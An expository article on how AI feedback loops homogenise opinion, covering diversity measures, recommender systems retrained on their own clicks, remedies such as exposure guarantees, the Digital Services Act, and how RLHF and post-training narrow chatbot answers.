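# Homogenisation and the loss of minority viewpoints in interacting AI systems and feedback loops

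## What it means for a viewpoint to be lost, and how the loss is measured

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of positions, claims or arguments in a population or a body of text. Many people now read, write and choose with the help of AI systems, and those systems learn from what people read, write and choose. This feedback loop can reduce variety without anyone intending it. Minority viewpoints, which only a small share of a population holds, are the most vulnerable because a smaller drop in their share is enough to eliminate them.

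The New York Times once published nine writers' answers to whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. One argued that religious purification rituals are above all a search for the sacred. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, later put the question to chatbots from five developers, and the typical essay from each one defended basic hygiene and advised readers to give up the pursuit of total sterility. Suppose that people writing on the subject now publish essays that began as chatbot drafts, and that developers train the next chatbots on what they find online. The religious argument makes up less of the new training text than of the old, so the next chatbots produce it less often and fewer readers come across it. After enough rounds it disappears, without anyone deleting it or having to dislike it.

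Developers train a language model, the program behind a chatbot, on a large body of text, and it then produces text of its own. An agent is a language model that acts or converses over several steps. In much of the research on homogenisation, agents read and answer one another's messages. A recommender system chooses items to show a person, such as the next video or news article, and usually learns from what people clicked. All of these can be part of a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it later learns from or the text it later responds to. The loop in the cleanliness example runs through training and would take months or years, whereas a loop in a discussion among agents happens within minutes.

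### Which views, and on which questions

A view that few people hold is different from a social minority, which is a group of people, such as the speakers of a regional language. Members of a social minority disagree with one another about many things and share many opinions with everyone else. The holders of a rare view may be scattered across every group, but sometimes they are concentrated in one social minority. If a group makes up 10 per cent of a population, and half its members hold a position that nobody outside the group holds, the position has a share of 5 per cent, and its disappearance removes the opinion of half the group.

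A model can also match the overall split of opinion in a population while misrepresenting every group within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still reproduces the population's even split. So showing that every rarely held view has survived does not show that a model describes a social minority correctly.

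Polarisation, the movement of opinion towards opposite ends of a question, can happen alongside homogenisation. In a town debating cars in its centre, one large camp might want to close all the streets to traffic, another might want to close none, and a few residents might want to close them only at weekends. If those few drift into the two large camps, the town becomes more divided and also loses one of its three positions.

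Whether the disappearance of a view is a loss depends on the question. If a group disagrees about the product of two numbers and then agrees on the right one, nothing of value is lost when the wrong answers disappear. If it agrees on a wrong number, anyone can find the error with a calculator. Contested questions can't be checked this way. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had AI agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and the political direction of a country. They chose these topics because convergence on a contested question "finds no right answer", so nobody could mistake it for agreement on the truth.

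People also change their minds for good reasons on contested questions, and some views deserve to lose support. But a fall in variety looks the same whether good reasons or a quirk of the software caused it. Many public disputes also mix the two kinds of question. A dispute over a fuel tax, for example, involves both how far the tax cuts emissions, which is an empirical question, and whether the cut justifies the burden on poorer drivers, which is not. Wu and Bodhwani point out that where a population really does agree, a model that gives a narrow range of answers describes it faithfully. A narrow range is a sign of loss only when it is compared with a record of what people thought beforehand, or of what people elsewhere think.

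### Where a view can drop out

A view may already be missing from what a language model writes on its own. Copies of one model share the same tendencies from their training, so asking more copies does little to bring the view back.

A viewpoint can also be present at the start and disappear as systems influence each other. In a discussion among agents, each reply becomes input to the next round, and who reads whom determines which arguments reach each agent.

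A view can also be lost in selection, when a recommender system doesn't show it or when developers train a model on the answers that human raters liked best. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so even a dataset with very diverse raters can, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, give them the chance to express only a narrow range of opinions. Kim and colleagues worry that evaluators who favour common arguments could reinforce a narrowing that began in the models.

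The remedy depends on how the view was lost. Fadel and colleagues argue that, in groups of agents, a loss inside the model calls for changing the model, while a loss through interaction calls for changing the rules of the discussion. To tell the two apart, they also let the same agents continue alone, as a control called a solo reference. Reweighting the answers a system already gives can raise a rare view from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, but it cannot restore a view that never appears. In a feedback loop, views dropped during selection one year are also missing from the text that the next year's model learns from.

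### Four measures

**Stance variance** treats each person or agent as a point on a line. A stance is the position a text takes on a question, and a human reader or a second model scores it, for instance from −1 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly for). With $N$ participants, stances $x_i$ and average stance $\bar{x}$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 .$$

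The variance of a group's stances is 0 when everyone holds the same stance and 1, its maximum, when half the group is at each end. A group unanimously for and a group unanimously against both score 0, so the variance does not show which position won. It also does not show how firmly people hold their positions. Fadel and colleagues therefore read it together with the number of agents on each side and their average distance from neutral. Variance does not measure differences in reasons either, so twenty people who support a policy equally strongly on twenty different grounds have a variance of 0.

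**Hill–Shannon diversity** drops the line and works with categories. A researcher sorts the positions or claims into $S$ groups, computes the share $p_i$ of each, and calculates

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where an empty group contributes nothing. The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which expresses how uncertain one would be about the group of a randomly drawn item. Ecologists devised the exponential form to count species, and Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), explains why they bother with it. A forest with sixteen equally common species is, by any ordinary understanding, twice as diverse as one with eight, yet its entropy is 4 against 3 (with logarithms to base 2). The exponential restores the 16 and the 8. The result reads as an effective number: a score of 3.2 means as much variety as 3.2 equally common views would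 give. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply it to the claims that chatbots make.

The formula belongs to a family with an adjustable setting, the order $q$:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

At order 0 this is a count of the views present, however rare. Orders below 1 give extra weight to rare views, and orders above 1 give extra weight to common ones. Hill–Shannon diversity is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1, where each view counts in proportion to its share. No setting is neutral, and Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree tell ecologists that they have to choose how sensitive their measure should be to rare types.

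*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) separates the number of types (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance) and the distance between them (disparity). Hill numbers measure variety and balance but not how much the views differ, so three versions of the same tax proposal score as high as three incompatible philosophies of taxation with the same shares.

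**The Vendi score** brings in that distance. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a function that rates the similarity of any two items, with 1 for identical ones. For $n$ texts this gives an $n \times n$ table of similarities, $K$. One divides the table by $n$ and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which here are never negative and add up to 1, and so can take the place of the shares:

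$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The Vendi score is $n$ if all $n$ texts are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) proves that if the texts fall into groups, with texts identical within each group and completely dissimilar across groups, the eigenvalues equal the groups' shares and the score equals Hill–Shannon diversity.

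The Vendi score is convenient because it doesn't require sorting texts into categories or comparing them with a human sample. Without that comparison, however, a high score can come from positions no human holds. The score also depends on the similarity function, which for text is usually an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. If the embedding model responds to style, the Vendi score measures variety of style. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures of this type. The Vendi score was among the better ones, but no measure responded to variety, balance or disparity alone, and some measures behaved differently when the embedding model changed. Pasarkar and Dieng point out that the standard form of the score can miss a rare class entirely, and they recommend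 orders below 1 for such cases.

**Coverage** is the share of the views found in a reference population that also appear in the output under study. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people hold and $O_M$ the set in the model's output, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} .$$

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, illustrate a version of this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its cattle answer matches two of the human answers and its swing answer matches another, so coverage is 3/4, with the belt missing. A second group of people would probably miss something too, so Yang and colleagues also compute the coverage that a new human sample of the same size achieves.

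Of the four measures, coverage most directly tracks which views have gone missing, but it ignores how often each view appears. Researchers must decide how present a view has to be to count as covered. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) counts a group of human views as covered once it appears anywhere in the generated text. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, in which people rate how well an answer represents their own view and the ratings must pass a threshold. A model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that nobody supports. To guard against this, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people in the reference population actually hold. Small samples can also make a rare view look extinct. If 5 per cent of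 texts express a view, a random sample of 20 texts will contain none of them about 36 per cent of the time.

### When diversity rises and a view disappears

Suppose 80 per cent of a population hold one view, 15 per cent a second and 5 per cent a third. After some rounds of a feedback loop, the shares are 50, 50 and 0. For the stance variance in the table, the first view is scored as −1, the second as +1 and the third as 0. For the Vendi score, the third view has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of 0 to each other.

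| Measure | 80 / 15 / 5 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance variance | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Hill–Shannon diversity | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Vendi score | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Coverage of the original three views | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The first state has an entropy of 0.179 + 0.285 + 0.150 = 0.613, so its Hill–Shannon number is the exponential of 0.613, or about 1.85. Two equal camps give exactly 2, so by this index the population became more diverse when its smallest view died out. This happens because a view with a 5 per cent share adds little to the effective number, and making the two larger camps equal raises the number by more than losing the smallest view lowers it.

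The ranking of the two states depends on the order of the Hill number. At order 0.5 the first state scores 2.27 and the second 2.00. At order 2 the first scores 1.50 and the second 2.00, and the two tie at an order of about 0.78. Hill numbers of any order don't show which views are present. If a newly invented position replaced the third view and took over its 5 per cent, every Hill number would stay the same.

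The index sometimes falls when a view is lost, as it should. Wu and Bodhwani consider a group whose answers split 70, 20 and 10 per cent and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. Hill–Shannon diversity falls from 2.23 to 1.84. Total variation distance, a common measure of the gap between two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares), is only 0.1. Many readers would take that for a good fit, although the model has dropped the answer given by one person in ten. Counting the surviving views without looking at their shares misleads in the opposite direction. A split of 98, 1 and 1 keeps all three views but has an effective number of only 1.12. A report that gives a diversity index therefore also needs to name the surviving views and give their shares. Without this information, readers cannot tell from a rise from 1.85 to 2.00 whether the view held by 5 per cent survived.

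## Recommender systems retrained on the clicks they caused

A viewpoint can disappear from people's feeds even if as many people hold it, and as many writers argue for it, as before. Research on how this happens began with recommender systems for films, music and shopping, and still mostly studies them. The loop works the same way for opinion pieces, but its effects may differ in size from those measured in these systems.

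### One turn of the loop

A recommender system starts from a prediction. For each user $u$ and item $i$ it computes a score $s(u,i)$, an estimate of how likely the user is to click on the item, watch it or buy it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a classic method, matrix factorisation. It turns past behaviour into a list of numbers $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each item, and combines them:

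$$s(u,i) = p_u^{\top} q_i .$$

An item scores highly for a user if people with similar histories chose it. The system ranks the items by score and shows the top of the list. Users click on some of what they see, the platform logs the clicks, and the next model learns from the log.

A missing click in that log is ambiguous. The user may have seen the item and ignored it, or may never have seen it. This problem is known as exposure bias, and a small example shows what it does to a minority viewpoint. Imagine a news site with 100 readers, one slot on its front page, and two articles that argue opposite sides of a question. The readers would click at these rates:

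| | 90 majority readers | 10 minority readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Article B | 10% | 90% | 18% |

If the site ranks by average click rate, it puts A in the slot for everyone and gets 46 clicks. Showing each group its preferred article would have drawn 54, so the site loses clicks as well as variety. After that, the log records responses only to A, so it gains no new evidence about B and makes the minority readers look like people who rarely click on anything.

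In this example the site knew the true averages. Suppose it must instead estimate the average of a third article, C, by showing it to five random readers. C's true average is 50 per cent, which is better than A's, but there is an even chance that it gets two clicks or fewer. Its recorded rate is then 40 per cent at most, so A keeps the slot, and C's record never improves because nobody sees C again. By contrast, an article with a lucky start gets the slot, so more readers see it and its recorded rate falls to the true one. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes simulations in which this loop makes popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so, which is called the amplification of popularity bias.

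Readers can drop out of the log too. Suppose each month a fifth of the readers who did not click leave the site, and newcomers join in the same proportions as the readers who stayed. With A in the slot, the majority loses 10 per cent of its members each month and the minority 18 per cent. After a year the minority's share falls from 10 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

### The first simulations

Outsiders can seldom experiment on a live platform, so researchers mostly simulate the users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several recommenders with an ideal one that knew those tastes exactly. The ideal recommender serves as a baseline because users with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway. The researchers measured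 the overlap between two users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

When the model was trained only once, the excess overlap was slight and soon faded. When it was retrained every round on choices it had influenced, users became more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them. This happened with every method except random recommendation, and the added similarity brought users no added benefit. The users who benefited least were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the model captures badly may be harmed more.

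Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Women were the minority group, with 28 per cent of the users and 25 per cent of the ratings. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders made suggestions, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films went into the users' profiles. A short derivation shows why popularity should build up. Let the log hold $|D|$ interactions with average item popularity $\bar P$, and let recommended items be more popular than that by $\theta$ on average. Adding $K$ accepted recommendations raises the average to

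$$\bar P + \frac{K\theta}{|D|+K},$$

so it rises for as long as $\theta$ stays above zero. In the simulation, average popularity went up under all three recommenders and the share of the catalogue that anyone saw went down. The genre profiles of men and women converged, and the women's profiles moved further from their starting point than the men's.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that these changes were in the recorded profiles, not in anyone's tastes. A simulated user's chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, so a simulated woman was as likely to accept a badly matched film at the top as a well matched one. The experiment shows how a system can lose its record of what a minority likes, but it cannot show whether real women would have accepted the recommendations.

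The departure of badly served users is the subject of Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model group $k$ has an expected $\lambda_k$ users and suffers an average error $R_k$. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stays, which shrinks as the error grows, and $b_k$ newcomers arrive:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k .$$

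In one of their examples, a system must pick a single point to serve two equal groups, at −1 and +1 on a line. If the error is the squared distance, the point with the lowest average error is 0, which gives both groups the same error. But under a plausible assumption about how error affects whether people stay, this balance is unstable. If chance makes one group slightly larger, the best point moves towards it, the other group's error rises and more of its members leave. In a separate simulation with a classifier, two groups began with 1,000 members each and similarly high accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost vanished from the data.

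### Broader for one person, narrower for everyone

Variety for each person and variety across the whole population can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten readers each read a different magazine, and a recommender then leads all of them to split their reading equally between their own magazine and an eleventh, a bestseller. Each reader's effective number of magazines (the Hill–Shannon diversity) rises from 1 to 2, while the group's falls from 10 to about 6.3.

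Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations built on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a simulated shopper picks from the recommended list and not independently, and retrained seven recommenders every month for two years. To measure concentration they used the Gini coefficient. For a person who has bought $d$ different items, item $i$ a total of $w_i$ times and the average item $\bar w$ times,

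$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|w_i-w_j|}{2d^2\,\bar w},$$

which is 0 when all the counts are equal and approaches 1 when one item dominates. As adoption rose from none to full, the average person's coefficient fell by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender. For most recommenders the coefficient for all purchases together rose. The overlap between shoppers grew by 110 per cent under one recommender and shrank by 33 per cent under another, so the loop does not always make people more alike.

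Four months later the group revised its reading in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight recommenders on Amazon purchases (1,021 people) and on listening histories from the music service Last.fm (366 people), at adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. In the end states, much as before, individuals' consumption was more even at higher adoption rates, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same simulated people from month to month, individual variety fell at every rate in both datasets. They conclude that the broadening seen in end-state comparisons is illusory.

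That conclusion goes too far. Individual variety fell even in the runs with zero adoption, where the recommender influences nobody, so at least part of the decline must come from how the simulated people choose for themselves. Their options are 40 per cent items that are popular with everyone, 40 per cent items they have often chosen before and only 20 per cent unfamiliar ones, and the first two groups reinforce themselves without any recommender. The zero-adoption runs serve as a baseline, as a solo reference does for groups of agents. Compared with that baseline, following recommendations generally left people with more even consumption.

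The Gini coefficient can change even when the range of items a person consumes barely does. Someone who has bought three different items once each has a coefficient of 0. If the same person buys one of them seven more times, the coefficient rises to 0.47, although the number of items is still three. Repeat purchases can therefore push the coefficient up as a history gets longer. The coefficient can also fall when people find hardly any new items, as happened under one recommender on Last.fm, where people spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

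The collective result is more robust, because the comparison with zero adoption agrees with the trend over time. On Amazon, one recommender raised the collective coefficient from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. In an illustration with a sample of products, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36 per cent higher at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while sales of every other item in the sample fell, in one case by 86 per cent. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is much larger relative to the number of users, the changes were small. This collective concentration is the main danger for minority viewpoints, because the rarest opinions may lose their last readers even when each reader comes across more opinions than before.

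The breadth of the categories a study uses also affects what it can detect. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites work in which diversity across broad categories masked convergence within subcategories. For example, a feed can keep the same share of immigration articles while the range of positions in them shrinks. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used 20 language models as viewers, and the category level that narrowed most changed during the run. A study that tracks only one level could therefore miss the worst narrowing.

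### How much people narrow their own feeds

The idea that personalisation shuts people in with content they already agree with goes by the name of the filter bubble, which the writer Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. Simulations can produce one easily, given suitable users. De Pasquale and colleagues give each user an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 and let it move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards whatever the system shows, $r$:

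$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t .$$

If the system shows content at 1 to users with opinions above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at opposite extremes. This model leaves out boredom, disagreement with the content and the influence of friends. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, let simulated users like, dislike or skip content and stop watching early, and found that viral content reduced polarisation. Neither result establishes how real people behave. Lower polarisation also doesn't protect rare views, because people who all watch the same viral video have less attention left for anything unusual.

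Field evidence is mixed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) summarises a 2015 Facebook study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that news feed ranking reduced how much people saw from the other political side, but that people's own choices reduced it more. The same paper cites Flaxman, Goel and Rao, who found in 2016 that getting news through search engines and social media was associated with more segregated audiences but also, for some readers, with more exposure to opposing views. Barlacchi and colleagues mention a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and an audit of YouTube in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content.

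The Facebook result is good evidence that the software is not to blame for everything, but weaker evidence that the loop is harmless. Once a system has been running for years, the effects of ranking and user choice are hard to separate, because the ranking has learned from earlier clicks and people can choose only among the posts that reach them. A study at one point in time also cannot show what many rounds of retraining would do. Some field evidence supports the collective effect. Barlacchi and colleagues report that Lee and Hosanagar ran controlled experiments at an online retailer and found that recommendations based on similar customers' behaviour broadened individual purchases but narrowed collective ones.

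Giving people control of their feed can have uneven results. Researchers at LinkedIn tested a political news recommender that showed users the interests and leanings it had inferred and let them adjust these. According to *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), users became more aware of being in a bubble, and most then received less extreme news, though some steered towards the extremes. Many moved from one side to the centre, which reduced the political diversity of the articles they saw, and a centrist feed can leave out minority viewpoints as thoroughly as a partisan one.

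### Exploration, guarantees and worst-group training

Exploration means showing some items that the system does not expect to do well, to learn about them. It would give another chance to article C, whose bad record came from five unlucky trials. Platforms can also correct the log by weighting clicks. If a site showed an article to one reader in a hundred, it can count each click on that article a hundred times. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could both reduce homogenisation and increase users' benefit. Weighting still requires some earlier exploration.

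Neither method helps article B. The site's estimate of B's average click rate, 18 per cent, is already accurate, and more data would only confirm it. B loses because the site shows everyone the same article in the slot and picks the one with the highest average click rate. The site could personalise the slot or change the goal, for instance by ranking articles on agreement across political camps instead of clicks.

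An exposure guarantee changes the goal by reserving a minimum share of attention for each group of items. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and audiences of 100, 100 and 10 people. Creator 1 suits the two large audiences, Creator 2 mainly suits the small one, and Creator 3 suits nobody. If everyone gets their best match, Creator 2 receives 10 of 210 views, or 4.8 per cent. Creators in the example tend to quit when their share of views is below 10 per cent, and if Creator 2 quits, the value of the small audience's best available match falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

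In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, raising Creator 2's exposure to the guaranteed 10 per cent means showing the work to 11 people in the second audience, who value it at 0.4 rather than 0.9. This reduces total value by 5.5 units out of 189, about 3 per cent. Extending the same guarantee to Creator 3 brings the loss to about 13 per cent. Guaranteeing exposure in proportion to how much people value the work avoids most of this extra loss, but they point out that Creator 3 may be the only one who represents some viewpoint. A platform then has to decide whether a view that almost nobody wants to read still deserves an audience, which it cannot determine from click data.

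Such guarantees need not hold at every moment. A system can track how far each group of items is behind its target and add a bonus to their scores until they catch up. This lets it show a political minority's articles mostly when interested readers are online. The system has to keep making these corrections because it keeps retraining on the clicks it caused. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes recommender systems as naturally tending towards unfairness, so a fair system must continuously counter that tendency.

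Worst-group training alters how the model learns. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect minorities whose members the system cannot identify, so their method looks only at errors. For each example with error $\ell$ it minimises the average of

$$\big[\max(0,\ \ell-\eta)\big]^2 ,$$

which ignores examples with an error below a threshold $\eta$ and puts heavy weight on the worst ones. The method needs an estimate of how small the smallest group might be, but no group labels. They tested it on autocomplete software trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers retyped tweets with its help and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the other tweets. The researchers assigned the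 dialects to the workers and simulated the long-run effects from their answers, so the experiment did not observe a real minority staying or leaving.

If the news site followed the worst-group principle, it would show A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Both groups would then click at about 37 per cent, and total clicks would fall from 46 to 37. Ninety readers would be served worse so that ten could be served better, which is the standard objection to judging an arrangement by its worst-off members. A technical objection is that examples with large errors may come from spammers or noise rather than from a minority, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

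Researchers mostly don't know whether any of these remedies lasts through repeated retraining. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested remedies over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Such tests matter because, in simulations they cite, a remedy worked at first and failed later. Thirteen of the 24 studies measured only performance (such as click rates), four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Just one dealt with news, and it measured only performance. The reviewers also note a shortage of shared simulators, although *T-RECS* (2021) offers one that reproduces the design of Chaney and colleagues.

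### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including negative effects on civic discourse and on the freedom and pluralism of the media. The assessment must consider the design of their recommender systems. They must then mitigate the risks they find, and the Act lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures. It sets no numerical standard for pluralism. A platform could report that its feed contains many outlets or topics without checking whether any viewpoint has lost its audience.

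The Act also requires these companies to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as interests. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows meets this requirement and removes predicted clicks from the ranking, though people may still choose to follow only accounts they agree with. A list of the most popular items also meets it, and TikTok announced in 2023 that its version would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Ranking by popularity could be worse for minority viewpoints than personalisation. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, it made randomly paired users more alike than any other method did, and the front page that gave article A to all 100 readers also used no profiling.

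Another provision, which may prove more useful for research, requires the same companies to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. If the data recorded what each user was shown as well as what they clicked, researchers could distinguish the views that users ignored from those they never saw.

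## Chatbots trained on the ratings of people who disagree

Readers can still search for an article that a recommender system has stopped showing, but a chatbot writes each answer afresh, and its training largely determines how often each view appears. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then turn it into a chatbot through several further steps, together called post-training. One of these steps, preference training, adjusts the model towards answers that raters prefer. Raters disagree on contested questions, and the usual way of combining their judgements can turn a modest majority among them into near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers.

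### How 70 per cent becomes almost everything

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to a question and a rater picks the better one. Developers pool the choices of all the raters and fit a reward model to them, a program that gives every answer a score $r$. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores predict the choices as follows:

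$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} .$$

The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) .$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the same probability before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this rule is

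$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{start}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}} ,$$

so each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer an answer in favour of closing a town centre to cars, 30 per cent prefer an answer against it, and the starting model gives each half the time. The fitted rewards then differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The penalty strength decides what happens next:

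| β | Odds of the majority's answer | Share of replies with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 0.02% |

At a β of 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in 4,800 replies. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds against the minority's answer would be more than 10³⁶ to one.

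The example assumes that the reward model fits the raters exactly, that only two answers are possible and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real reward models contain errors, and developers often stop training early, so the figure of 4,800 is not a forecast for any particular chatbot. Stopping early does not change the target of the training.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the minority's answer only 10 per cent of the time, the answer would make up 4.5 per cent of replies after training, even at a β of 1. If it gave the minority's answer 90 per cent of the time, the share after training would be 79 per cent. Training cannot introduce an answer that the starting model never gives, however highly the raters score it.

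### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on this dependence on the starting model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They coined the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which minority preferences practically disappear, and showed that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. When they drew random pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the probability, while the reward model was much less lopsided. But a lopsided pair is weak evidence that the starting model gives too little probability to one of two opinions. A text's probability is a product over all its words, so a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one, and people can phrase the same opinion in countless ways.

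Slocum and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, blame the KL penalty for the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the expected reward causes it, and that the penalty only counteracts it. The mathematics supports the later paper. With no penalty, the model would always give an answer that 51 per cent of raters prefer, and in the table a stronger penalty preserves more of the minority's share. The real fault of the penalty is that a single number controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the starting model, so developers cannot get more of one without more of the other.

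Pooling raters' preferences introduces error, separately from any effect of β. Suppose nine raters in ten belong to a group that prefers answer A 80 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a group that prefers it 20 per cent of the time. The pooled preference is 74 per cent, 6 points from the larger group's preference and 54 from the smaller group's. With any two groups, the pooled figure differs from the preference of a group with share $\eta$ by $(1-\eta)$ times the difference between the groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound of this kind for the reward model and call it an impossibility result.

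They also tested it using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

### What post-training removes, and when

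Measurements on real models show a clear narrowing, but they suggest it has more causes than the theory identifies. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared people's answers to survey questions with those of models before and after post-training. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance rose for almost all the models they tested.

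A comparison of the first and last versions cannot tell which step did it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every step. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two chatbot versions went through the same steps with different data. Think learned from reasoning written by two other models, and Instruct, which began from a partly trained Think, learned from a wider mix of sources. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity:

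| Step | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample answers) | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

Across all tasks, the Vendi score of the 16 answers, a measure of their diversity, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss in both versions, even though it involves no ratings. Models that skipped it and preference training, and went straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, kept 93 per cent of the diversity. Word choice stayed as varied as before or became more varied, so a reader could easily mistake the varied wording for a range of views.

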